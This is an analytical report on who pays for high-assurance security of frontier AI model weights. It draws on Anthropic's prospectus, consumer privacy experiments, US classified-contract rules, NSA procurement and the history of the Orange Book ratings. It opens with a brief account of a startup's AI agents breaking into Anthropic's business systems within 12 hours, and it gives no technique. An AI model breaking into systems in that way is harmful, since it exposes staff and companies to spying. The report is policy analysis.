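In October 2026 customers learned that Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems. They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access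 path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached customers' conversations, source code or weights.

No customer appears to have announced that it was leaving or renegotiating because of the intrusion. That is weak evidence that customers do not care, because large buyers negotiate in private, their contracts often run for a year or more, and only about six weeks have passed.

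Anthropic's statement could reasonably have satisfied a customer concerned only about its own conversations, but one that cared about the weights had more to ask. A spy can learn from internal messages who works on what and who is unhappy, which helps in choosing an employee to deceive or bribe. An SL4 attacker would also have far more people and time than Cathedral, which is a startup. If any customer pressed Anthropic on this point, it seems to have done so quietly, whereas Microsoft's objection to the retention rule was in the news almost at once.

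On its Claude Enterprise page, Anthropic reassures buyers that it offers them the same practices that protect its most sensitive research. That may well be true of access controls and activity logs, but a customer can't tell from an office product how the company guards its weights against a foreign intelligence service.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026, the same week as the news of the intrusion. Companies must use this document to tell investors what could hurt the business, so it gives some idea of what Anthropic thinks could drive customers away.

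Customers ask AI companies for protections on data retention. Mowshowitz points to a discussion of Fable's retention problem on page 49. Customers also ask for protection from political disputes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections. These customers would presumably want protection against losing the service or their own government contracts.

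The prospectus treats protecting weights from theft as an expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against weight theft. The company also warns that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth.

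Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $5.6 billion a month, so if the new model raised revenue by 5 per cent, each month of delay would cost about $280 million in sales. This estimate is rough, because the 5 per cent is a guess and the calculation leaves out research that the model could have sped up inside the company. Still, the delay is better evidence that someone, in this case the developer, pays for weight security than anything customers have done. It fits the internal market described earlier, where slower research is the equivalent of a premium.

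Anthropic has unusual freedom to spend money on security that its customers do not pay for. The cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects. A director who delays a model to protect strangers is therefore acting within their legal duties. But this legal status does not make customers pay for the security, and the company warns investors that its wider duties may conflict with its financial performance.

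Investor documents have their own slant. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in a September essay that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. That may be true of safety that customers notice, such as a model that doesn't leak their files or delete their database. The retention dispute suggests it is harder when the safety protects people other than the customer.

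### The risks that business buyers avoid

CNAS expects enterprise buyers to be more averse to risk than consumers, and this evidence supports that. Some companies held back from using one of the best models available because data would be stored for 30 days. That doesn't mean they will pay to avoid every risk.

The AI risk that businesses and consumers meet most often is probably a wrong answer. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, 51 per cent of those whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one bad outcome, and nearly a third reported trouble from inaccurate output. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it may be keen to find problems, but inaccuracy is a plausible complaint. Each such failure harms the company that reports it.

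Customers also risk losing access to a model. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently over a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. According to *Who pulls the plug*, a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic could not practically screen out every foreign national, so it turned both models off for every customer, including companies that had built their work around Fable 5. A buyer who remembers this will want a second supplier and a contract that covers interruptions, and may also dislike the longer outages that SL5 could bring.

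Some companies do worry about foreign states. Microsoft does not let its employees use DeepSeek, and its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the reasons were data vulnerability and Chinese propaganda, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. These are worries about what the state could learn from Microsoft or tell its staff. Yet in early 2025 Microsoft began offering its customers a DeepSeek model that runs on Microsoft's machines and whose weights anyone can download, including foreign intelligence agencies.

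The popularity of such open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, suggests that businesses do not value secrecy of the weights for its own sake. CNAS sees considerable demand for them. Buyers choose them because they are cheap, because they can run them privately, and because nobody can switch them off. A cautious buyer, such as a hospital that is very careful with its own records, might even prefer an open-weight model, and it would not need to worry about theft of the weights because they are already public.

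Open-weight models are less capable than frontier models, so their buyers' preferences may not be the ones that matter. A company might not care who holds last year's model but still care who holds one that can break into its network. Even so, that company has more reason to want a law or a treaty than to pay a supplier extra for security, because securing one supplier would not protect it from thefts elsewhere.

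### What consumers pay for

Consumers have much less bargaining power than a bank, and they get much weaker terms. The retention dispute did not affect them, because Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans. When OpenAI previewed its zero-retention system in August, it offered the system to eligible businesses and software developers, but not to ChatGPT subscribers. In August 2025 Anthropic had asked consumers to choose whether it could train on their chats, which it would store for up to five years if they agreed. This change did not apply to business customers.

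No experiments seem to have measured what consumers would pay to protect an AI company's weights from theft by a state. The closest ones concern internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers, for which several governments have introduced security labels.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) used a discrete choice experiment, in which participants choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in price, features and security label. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much people would pay for each attribute. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label and were willing to pay extra for it. However, they spent no real money, and people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices, especially when the experiment has just drawn their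 attention to security.

*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) dealt with that problem by giving 180 online participants choices with real consequences, so they had nothing to gain from exaggerating. They still paid a significant premium for devices with better practices. The premium was largest for cloud storage that removed their identity from their data and smallest for multi-factor login instead of a password, mainly because participants found it inconvenient. With 180 people the exact sums are uncertain, but the preference for privacy over inconvenient protection is relevant to AI.

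In an experiment for *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues had people shop online with a search tool that rated each store's privacy policy. Participants paid about 60 cents more, on items costing around $15, to buy from a store with a better rating. That is 4 per cent, the same as the SL5 surcharge in the previous section's invented example. On a $20 monthly subscription, it would be 80 cents.

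So the price alone might not put consumers off, but they would see little for their money. In all three experiments, the buyer's own home or information was at stake, and the buyer had a rating or description to compare. An AI subscriber who pays 80 cents for SL5 gets a model that behaves exactly as before, with no label showing the added security. Most of the 4 per cent would probably disappear under those conditions.

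People are also less careful with other people's security than with their own. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked MIT undergraduates for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza. The offer made students more willing to give real addresses, even those who had said they cared about privacy. Most of the loss of privacy fell on the friends. A subscriber choosing between a secure developer and a cheaper one faces a similar choice, except that the people harmed by weak security are strangers.

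Opinion polls suggest more concern about AI than these purchases do. CNAS cites a recent poll in which 57 per cent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite. Seventy per cent expected it to reduce job opportunities, and only 7 per cent expected an increase. Sellers have warned customers too. Anthropic's S-1, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), acknowledges concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if someone misused, replicated or weaponised it, and calls the company's own safeguards incomplete. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, a rate that Mowshowitz considers disappointing. Much of that revenue comes from businesses, so its growth is weak evidence of how consumers who fear AI behave.

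People can fear AI and still pay for it because the free-rider problem applies here too. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate jobs gains nothing by being the only one to cancel a subscription, and would do better to vote for rules that bind every developer. CNAS is unsure whether that will happen, and notes that Americans have mostly disliked social media companies for several years but little new regulation has followed.

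## How do defence and intelligence agencies get high-assurance security built?

Defence and intelligence agencies routinely buy protection against foreign spies. Suppose the US Air Force wants a new radar. An adversary with the design could work out how to hide an aircraft from it. The Air Force doesn't build radars, so a private company has to hold the design for years and protect it from the same states that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against.

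Since 1993, the US government has used the National Industrial Security Program to protect classified information held by companies. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires contractors to protect this information to a standard equivalent to the government's own, so a contractor can't decide that some risks are too expensive to guard against.

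### The state's own secret

If a rival state copies the radar design, the Air Force bears the loss, as with the F-35 plans. The radar maker may lose very little, since the Air Force has already paid it and might even hire it to design the replacement. On its own, the company would have about as little reason to spend heavily on security as the bank in the earlier example has to pay for SL5. But here the party that bears the loss is also the customer, so it can insist on protection.

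The Air Force first classifies the design. Officials label information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced.

A frontier developer's weights usually fail that condition, because the developer trained the model with its own money and owns the result. The developer cannot volunteer its weights for classification either. A contractor that develops something sensitive on its own can ask an agency to classify it, and must protect it in the meantime. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can agree only if the material incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received, and the government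 at least partly owns or controls the material, or had it produced. A model that a developer fine-tuned for the Air Force on secret files could qualify, but the shared weights it started from would not.

Nuclear technology is an exception. The Department of Energy may classify private work on nuclear weapons and materials even if the government had no part in it, but this power required a special law.

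### The specification and the clearances

The Air Force then attaches a security specification to the contract, listing which information needs protection. The radar's range might be secret while the shape of its housing is not. The company can suggest changes and appeal decisions it thinks are wrong, eventually to an interagency panel, but the customer has the final say over what the contract protects. By contrast, a supplier seeking an ISO 27001 certificate mostly decides for itself what to protect.

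A company needs a clearance before it can see classified material, and it can't apply for one itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires access. The government then checks the company's record and foreign ownership, and investigates its most senior manager and its security officers. A cleared company may not use its clearance in advertising. A frontier developer therefore couldn't get a clearance just to reassure its customers, or advertise one it got for a contract.

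Employees must also hold a clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. Government investigators vet them, sometimes with a polygraph test, and automated checks of official records continue after they start work. The company must keep the number of cleared staff to a minimum, and it must report troubling information about its employees and any stranger who seems to be trying to obtain secrets.

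A frontier developer would find it hard to copy the government's vetting of staff. To withstand the most capable states, it would have to find employees whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, and a private employer lacks the government's files and investigative powers. The government also gives managers of cleared companies classified reports on current threats. But the vetting restricts whom a company can use. Foreign nationals can get only limited access to classified material, and none to Top Secret material, and frontier developers rely heavily on foreign researchers.

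### Who pays for the guards

A standard clause in classified contracts, *Security Requirements* (2021), binds the contractor to the programme's rules. If the government later tightens its security requirements and this raises the contractor's costs, the contractor is entitled to an "equitable adjustment", which normally means the government pays a higher price.

Contractors can also recover the general cost of protecting their sites. Part 31 of *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten purchasing regulations, lets them charge for guards' wages and equipment, depreciation on things like fences and vaults, and "necessary expenses to comply with military requirements". Guards protect every project on a site, so the company treats their wages as an overhead and spreads them across its contracts.

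Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs, including a share of its overheads. Under a fixed-price contract, officials may use the same rules on allowable costs to judge whether a price is reasonable, but the two sides agree only on the total. If the contractor then spends more on guards than it planned, it usually has to cover the difference itself.

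Suppose the radar maker spends $10 million a year on security, and reimbursable defence contracts make up 90 per cent of its business. The government pays $9 million of that. The hypothetical developer from earlier has $50 billion in revenue and an SL5 bill of $2 billion a year. If it sold $500 million of services to defence agencies on the same terms, those agencies would make up 1 per cent of its business and pay about $20 million of the bill. Its shareholders or other customers would have to pay the remaining $1.98 billion.

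Even the $20 million is optimistic, because when an agency buys a commercial product at its market price, officials normally don't examine the seller's costs. The developer would then recover its security spending only if it charged all its customers more.

### Inspection and exclusion

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects contractors for the defence department and many other agencies, visits the radar maker regularly. It usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced, and it may examine any area or container under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its most senior manager on the site certifies the result in writing.

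A defence contractor that loses classified information must investigate and report the loss, naming whoever was mainly responsible and the disciplinary action it took. After an intrusion into a classified computer system, it must report immediately, send in any malicious software it has isolated, and let officials examine its equipment on request.

These inspections provide some assurance, but they mainly check that a contractor follows the rules. An inspector can find every safe locked and every visitor signed in without learning whether a foreign intelligence service could get the radar design. RAND recommends that outside teams imitate the relevant attackers, which would test this more directly.

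The government can punish a company that fails to meet its security requirements. It can suspend the company's eligibility for classified work, which stops it from winning new classified contracts, or revoke it, which forces the company to return or dispose of all its classified material. Revocation could ruin a company that depends on defence contracts, but it might have little effect on an AI developer that earned 1 per cent of its revenue from them.

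Officials also have a broader power to exclude suppliers. Under Part 40 of *FAR Overhaul*, the defence secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence can each order the agencies under their authority to stop buying from a named company or remove its products. These orders can cover cloud services. Separate laws bar several foreign suppliers, including Huawei and Kaspersky.

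It isn't clear that officials could use this power against a developer that let a foreign state copy its weights. The regulation defines supply chain risk as the danger that someone will tamper with a product, or extract data from it, to spy on its users or disrupt what they do. A state that copies the weights and uses them elsewhere does not change the agency's systems.

### How the NSA bought secure communications

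The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications, used to go much further than the radar example. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how NSA experts decided which technology the government needed, gave companies detailed instructions for making it, and held them to strict secrecy. Stephen Walker, who ran computer security policy in the defence secretary's office around 1980, said the agency's attitude was that it would write the contract, give security clearances to all the company's people and tell the company exactly what to do, "and you'll do it only my way".

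The NSA wanted as few people as possible to know how an encryption machine worked, because even a general idea could help an enemy break its codes. The approach also drew on American work on secure communications that went back to the First World War and had been very successful in the Second.

The NSA probably also knew more than its suppliers about how a capable state would attack their products, because it attacked other countries' systems itself. A bank that sends a questionnaire to an AI company knows less than the company does, and mostly has to accept its answers or an auditor's report. Much of what the NSA brought to its contracts was expertise, which a customer can't get just by paying more.

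The method suited machines that only the government needed. Walker thought it was wrong for ordinary computers, because he wanted companies to build security into the products they sold to everyone. His campaign helped produce the Orange Book, the government's criteria for rating the security of computer systems.

### The STU-III telephone

In the 1980s the NSA ran a more open project to build the STU-III, a desk telephone that encrypted calls. According to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, the agency involved companies in the design from the start. Five companies submitted competing designs, and three of them, AT&T, Motorola and RCA, went on to develop products. The first phones arrived less than three years after the contract award, which followed years of research. The STU-III cut the cost of secure calling from more than $10,000 per phone to about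 $2,000.

The competition probably helped lower the price, but the size of the order must also have mattered. A company will pay for a production line if it expects to sell many phones, and here the main customer was also running the project. The NSA's approval was also worth money to the makers because it allowed officials to use the phones for classified conversations.

A secure telephone protects a call only if the person at the other end has one too. A defence contractor that bought a STU-III secure phone on its own would have paid about $2,000, mainly for the benefit of whoever it called. In 1990 the defence department therefore bought several thousand of the phones and lent most of them to contractors. This is a small example of a customer paying for security on other companies' premises because it couldn't be safe without it.

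The STU-III is a limited model for SL5 because a telephone is much simpler to secure than a frontier developer. Government money and competition did produce a much cheaper secure phone in a few years, and its makers profited. But the phone did one job, and the NSA could examine the design before approving it, after which every phone made was the same. A user unlocked the encryption with a small plastic key, without which the STU-III worked as an ordinary phone, so people mostly had to guard the key. A frontier developer has to protect an entire organisation, with thousands of staff, software that changes daily, and weights that run on a large number of chips.

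The project also limited who could take part. In the programmes it sponsored, the NSA shared its technology directly only with majority American-owned companies, which excluded allied suppliers and the extra competition they might have brought.

### Classified clouds

The closest modern equivalent is cloud computing for secret work. In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hired Amazon to build a private version of Amazon's cloud for the US intelligence agencies. Amazon built data centres with no connection to the internet and staffed them with cleared people. Several larger contracts have followed.

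| Customer | Year | Suppliers | Announced or reported size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA, for the intelligence agencies | 2013 | Amazon | $600 million over ten years |
| CIA, for the intelligence agencies | 2020 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Possibly tens of billions of dollars over 15 years |
| NSA | 2021, confirmed in 2022 after a protest | Amazon | Up to $10 billion |
| US defence department | 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion in total, to 2028 |
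| Australian government | 2024 | Amazon | At least A$2 billion over ten years |

Most of these figures are ceilings, so the agencies may spend much less. They also include ordinary storage and computing, and the defence department's contract covers unclassified as well as secret work, so it is hard to tell how much of the money pays for security. IBM offered the CIA a lower price in 2013 and protested when it lost, but the CIA preferred Amazon's technical approach overall, so its choice doesn't show that it paid extra for security.

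The sums are modest. The CIA's first contract paid Amazon about $60 million a year, which was enough to build a separate cloud for some of the government's most sensitive files. If the defence department spent its whole $9 billion, split equally among the four suppliers, each would get roughly $400 million a year.

The suppliers could do this fairly cheaply because they built separate systems. Amazon did not have to bring its public cloud up to the CIA's standard, or make other customers such as shops and film studios pay for security-cleared engineers, because all the files the CIA wanted to protect were in the new data centres.

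A secure enclave for an AI model works the same way, and several developers' models now run on classified networks. As with any enclave, the agency does not pay for extra protection of the copies of the weights on the developer's main systems.

### Costs, delays and lapses

High assurance has been slow and expensive even for the defence department. In the 1980s, engineers tried to prove mathematically that a computer system would keep its secrets. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe an early project to do this for a program of just over 4,000 lines. A trained specialist could prove perhaps two to six lines a day, so the program would have taken one person between three and nine years, and fewer than 200 people had the skills. Software has since made such proofs much quicker.

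Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, began in 1984. Blacker received the government's highest security rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The first system to earn that rating, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than 30 copies of its original version and never broke even.

Government agencies can also be free riders. In 1972 a panel of experts told the US Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year because none of its computers could safely hold secrets that only some of their users were allowed to see. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme to fix this. Researchers made good progress, but the funding abruptly stopped in 1976. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that senior Air Force officers may have doubted that their service should pay to solve a problem the whole defence department shared. The 5,000 customers in the earlier example reasoned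 in much the same way.

The system also sometimes fails to keep secrets from foreign states. In the 1970s Christopher Boyce, a cleared clerk at the defence contractor TRW, worked in a vault that handled secret communications with the CIA. He and a friend sold material from it to the Soviet Union. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter. They apparently didn't reach the most sensitive files, which were on computers cut off from the internet. This supports strict isolation, but the theft also shows how much an enemy can learn from files outside the classified system.

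The cloud contracts have also had lapses. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data for the US defence department. American "digital escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge what they were doing. Microsoft ended the practice after the story appeared, which suggests that ProPublica did some of the checking that the department should have done.

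Perhaps the closest parallel to stolen weights is the theft of the NSA's own hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in 2016, and in 2017 North Korean hackers used one to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The tools were files that worked as well for the thief as for the owner, and many of the victims had nothing to do with the NSA. The agency lost the tools even though it had the expertise, the money and a strong motive to protect them.

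This evidence does not establish a failure rate, because the public hears about some of the failures and almost none of the successes among the roughly 10,000 American companies that hold clearances. But it suggests that copying the government's methods would not be enough to get a developer to SL5.

### Compared with a frontier developer

| | Radar for the Air Force | AI model sold to the public |
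| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the asset? | The government owns or controls the secret design | The developer owns the weights |
| Who loses if a state copies it? | Mostly the customer | Mostly people outside the sale, and to some extent the developer |
| Who specifies the protection? | The customer, in the contract and in federal rules | The developer; customers specify protection only for their own data |
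| Who vets the staff? | Government investigators | The developer, within the limits on private employers |
| Who pays? | The customer, through the price or overheads | The developer, out of its margin |
| Who checks? | Government inspectors, sometimes unannounced | Mostly auditors that the developer hires and experts that it invites |
| What follows a failure? | The company can lose its clearance and its classified work | No set penalty, and customers may never find out |

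A frontier developer has a motive for security that the radar maker lacks. The radar maker is guarding somebody else's secret, whereas the developer is guarding its own most valuable property and doesn't want a competitor to get it. That motive probably explains much of the security that developers already have, but it is weaker against a state that would use the stolen weights quietly and never compete for customers.

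The radar maker also has an easier job. It can keep the design in a locked area, let in only the few dozen people who need it, and leave the design unused for a week without harm. An AI developer has to use the weights every second to answer millions of people, and its researchers want to experiment on them.

A government can help companies improve their security without buying anything from them. Under a programme for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the Department of Homeland Security can already clear private companies to receive classified information. A government could share threat reports with AI developers in the same way, or help vet their staff, and the developers could still sell to the public. It could also require inspections by law, as governments do for banks.

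Payment for security is harder to separate from ownership of the secret. Under the cost rules, the Air Force can pay for the radar maker's vault because the vault protects the Air Force's secret. An official who wanted to reimburse an AI developer for SL5 would have to argue that protecting the developer's own commercial product was a necessary cost of the government's contract, even though a secure enclave would protect the government's files for far less.

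## Has government buying ever raised security across the commercial market?

Radar makers and cloud companies built their most secure systems only for governments, but a frontier developer sells much the same model to everyone. A closer precedent would therefore be a government that required security in the ordinary commercial products it bought, so that other customers benefited too. The US government has tried this several times. Its most ambitious attempt began in 1983 with a rating scheme for computer systems. The features in the scheme's lower levels are now normal in commercial products, but very few customers bought systems rated at the levels designed to resist spies.

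### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once from separate terminals. As the 1972 panel told the Air Force, none of these computers could safely hold secrets that only some users were cleared to see. Smith (2001) recalls in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* that defence officials called computers holding secrets that not all their users were cleared to see "felony boxes", because anyone who set up one that leaked could face serious legal penalties.

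At first the US Defense Department paid contractors to build secure systems for it. In the late 1970s it adopted Stephen Walker's plan to publish security criteria for computer makers' ordinary products to meet, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The makers disliked this less than the prospect of building to government specifications. Schaefer explains in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the department also had trouble keeping its special-purpose systems running, because manufacturers dropped the hardware and the original developers moved on. The department set up an evaluation centre inside the NSA in 1981, and Schaefer became its chief scientist.

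The centre evaluated products free of charge and published a list of those that passed. Makers could mention the list in their advertising, and purchasing officials could use it in their specifications. Some experts wanted each maker to choose the requirements its product would be judged against, to suit the product's purpose. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, had spent years in defence procurement and thought that purchasing officials couldn't judge between competing technical designs. He wanted a single scale of ratings, so that an official had only to ask for a certain rating or higher.

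Schell won the argument. In August 1983 the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. A product that failed every other level got a D. The table lists those other levels and the number of evaluations Lipner counts at each.

| Rating | What it required, beyond the level below | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Users log in and can control who opens their files | 1 |
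| C2 | A record of what each individual user does | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | Rules that cover the whole system, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core, simple enough for experts to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security rules | 4 |

The lower levels mostly added security features, while the higher ones increasingly added assurance that those features worked. A1 was essentially B3 with a formally verified design, so users would notice almost no difference between the two.

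The centre's staff expected makers to get their existing products rated C2, then work upward. They nicknamed B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because it would introduce makers and customers to the labels that the higher levels relied on. They assumed that commercial customers, as well as the military, would want these controls, and that makers would build B2 to A1 systems to meet the demand.

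Instead, 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below. Defence department guidance didn't recommend even B1 for machines holding secrets that some of their users weren't cleared to see, which was the problem the Orange Book was written to solve. The 76 include repeat evaluations of the same products. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and its SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

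### What the higher levels cost

The best cost figures come from LOCK, a secure computer that the NSA's centre commissioned in 1987 for about $23 million over five years. Smith, who worked for the company that built it, had detailed time records because LOCK was a government contract. The work needed only for high assurance, mostly formal specifications and proofs, took about 44,000 of the project's 211,000 hours. This work added 58 per cent to the cost of the most security-critical software and 26 per cent to that of the whole programme.

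A quarter more development cost is a lot less than one might expect. LOCK used a separate processor to make its security decisions, and it ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of an ordinary computer from the same hardware supplier. If these had been the only drawbacks, many agencies could have afforded A1.

Buyers had reasons to doubt that they were getting their money's worth. The mathematical work found 68 per cent of the flaws that LOCK's team detected in its most critical security mechanisms. But when the team turned LOCK into a mail system for military sites, only 14 per cent of the flaws it found were of a kind that such methods could detect. The proofs covered only whether secrets could flow to the wrong users, and most of the problems were of other kinds.

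Delay was the larger problem. The National Academies report, published in 1991, found that the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, often after newer technology had overtaken the product. Many evaluators were recent graduates with little experience of complex systems. The criteria were also less precise than their writers had believed. Schaefer says that when evaluators and makers disagreed about what a sentence meant, a ruling could take weeks to years, and rulings tended to add requirements. A maker might have to choose a design before it knew whether the centre would accept it.

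Most commercial customers also didn't have the problem the higher levels solved. A bank has no Top Secret clearances, and it worries more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it. Lipner says it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers wouldn't use the label system. Even the military found it awkward, and a secure email system built on the standard military model was almost unusable in a navy experiment.

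An early case showed how little slowdown customers would accept. The centre's first draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on for its mainframes, as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF got a C1, the only one the centre ever awarded. In both accounts of why, IBM accepted the lower rating to keep its customers' computers fast. Lipner recalls that RACF lacked a control that stopped new files from containing remnants of deleted ones, and that IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the machine too much. Schaefer says IBM let customers turn off the activity records to gain speed.

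### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers, came closest to testing whether a mainstream company could sell an A1 system. Its VAX computers were common in universities, companies and government. In 1981 the company began work on a "security kernel" for them, a small program that runs beneath the normal operating system and controls all access to the machine.

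Digital's engineers wanted customers to keep their existing software. According to Karger, Zurko and colleagues in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, they first considered building a secure imitation of VMS, the main VAX operating system. It would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and they judged that updating it whenever VMS changed would cost too much for the "limited market" for A1 systems. They chose instead to divide one computer into several virtual computers, each running its own copy of VMS or Digital's version of Unix with only small changes. A Secret copy and a Top Secret copy could share the hardware without sharing files.

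The kernel worked well enough for the engineers to use it themselves. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers were logged in to it, writing and testing its next version. They had a prototype by 1984 and began full testing at outside sites in late 1989. By their own account, those tests went very well. They were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small, and that cancelling was a better business decision than selling at a loss. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. Both may have been right, since a product can have customers who need it but too few to cover its costs.

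Several things reduced demand for the kernel. After eight years of development, the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive next to Digital's newest ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in an office, and customers who tried the kernel complained. Many organisations were also moving from large shared computers to a machine on each desk, which reduced the need to keep users apart on one computer. Digital had plans to address all of these problems, but Lipner didn't believe sales would ever repay the extra work.

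The US government also made the kernel harder to sell. A maker needed case-by-case approval to export any system that was rated B3 or A1, or could be, even to a NATO ally. The National Academies committee found that officials had granted every such application in the previous three years, about 15 a year. The rule still discouraged makers, because large computer companies often earned half or more of their revenue abroad and their biggest customers wanted the same system in every country. No maker would put B3 security into its main product if that meant applying for a munitions licence to sell it abroad. The NSA's own centre was encouraging companies to build such systems, but the agency also had a reason to want few of them abroad, where they could make its spying harder. The committee thought a high rating alone did not justify restricting exports.

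Other companies made similar choices. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a security firm. Honeywell dropped the extra proofs needed for an A1 rating on its next version of SCOMP after its marketing staff estimated that the rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3.

### What agencies put in their tenders

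Makers had expected at least government agencies to insist on the ratings. The National Academies committee collected 30 requests for proposals from 1989, in which government agencies told suppliers what they wanted to buy. Ten came from the defence department and 20 from civilian agencies.

| What the document contained | Number out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No stated security requirement | 5 |
| Standards set by the NSA's centre or the civilian standards agency | 13 |
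| A requirement for access controls | 13 |
| A requirement for activity records | 6 |

Five of the ten defence tenders cited the standards, and only two of those specified an Orange Book level. That is strikingly few six years after the defence department published the criteria, though the sample is small and the committee didn't present it as representative.

Even agencies that officially required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, did the job and worked with their existing systems. In 1990 the Air Force was adopting a Sybase database designed for B1, although the centre hadn't finished writing the rules for rating databases. Suppliers could also complain that a strict requirement limited competition. The Air Force dropped C2 from one purchase of personal computers because no product met it. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a participant who described, from the seller's side,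 how tenders would imply strong security and officials would then waive or water down the requirement.

While the defence department was turning the Orange Book into an official standard, which took until the end of 1985, more than one agency asked for it to be optional. They argued that nobody had confirmed a real threat to computer security and that it made no sense to build costly defences against an unconfirmed one.

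Makers therefore lost little by ignoring the ratings and gained only briefly by meeting them. The committee reported that the first company to sell a secure product could charge a premium for a year or two, after which customers expected the same features in every product at the normal price. This could be good for security in general, because it makes features standard, but it gives a company little reason to spend eight years developing one. Makers also told the committee that customers often described the security they would like but never said they would refuse a product without it.

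### "C2 by '92"

The government then asked for less. In July 1987 a national policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required federal agencies and their contractors to install C2 protections by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information.

Most makers could get their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation, and every customer then received the same version. Makers had to add or improve features such as individual logins, file permissions and a record of who did what. This took some effort, because evaluators also demanded design documents that many companies had never written and their programmers didn't need. Lipner points out that the policy almost enforced itself as a result, since an agency would have struggled to find a commercial operating system that hadn't been through a C2 evaluation.

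The centre and its successors completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, peaking at 17 in 1994. Lipner takes this increase as a sign that the policy worked. The increase is not clear evidence of that, because about 25 of the later evaluations were at B1, which the policy didn't require, and about 20 were at C2. He warns that repeat evaluations of the same products inflate the B1 figure. B1 systems were usually separate products that cost more and ran more slowly than the same company's standard one, so their growth did little for commercial customers.

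A C2 rating was a weaker sign of protection against real attacks than a buyer might have assumed. In 1996 the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer that was not connected to a network and had its floppy disk drives disabled, so it did not cover a machine that an agency had connected to its office network.

### Was the government too small a customer?

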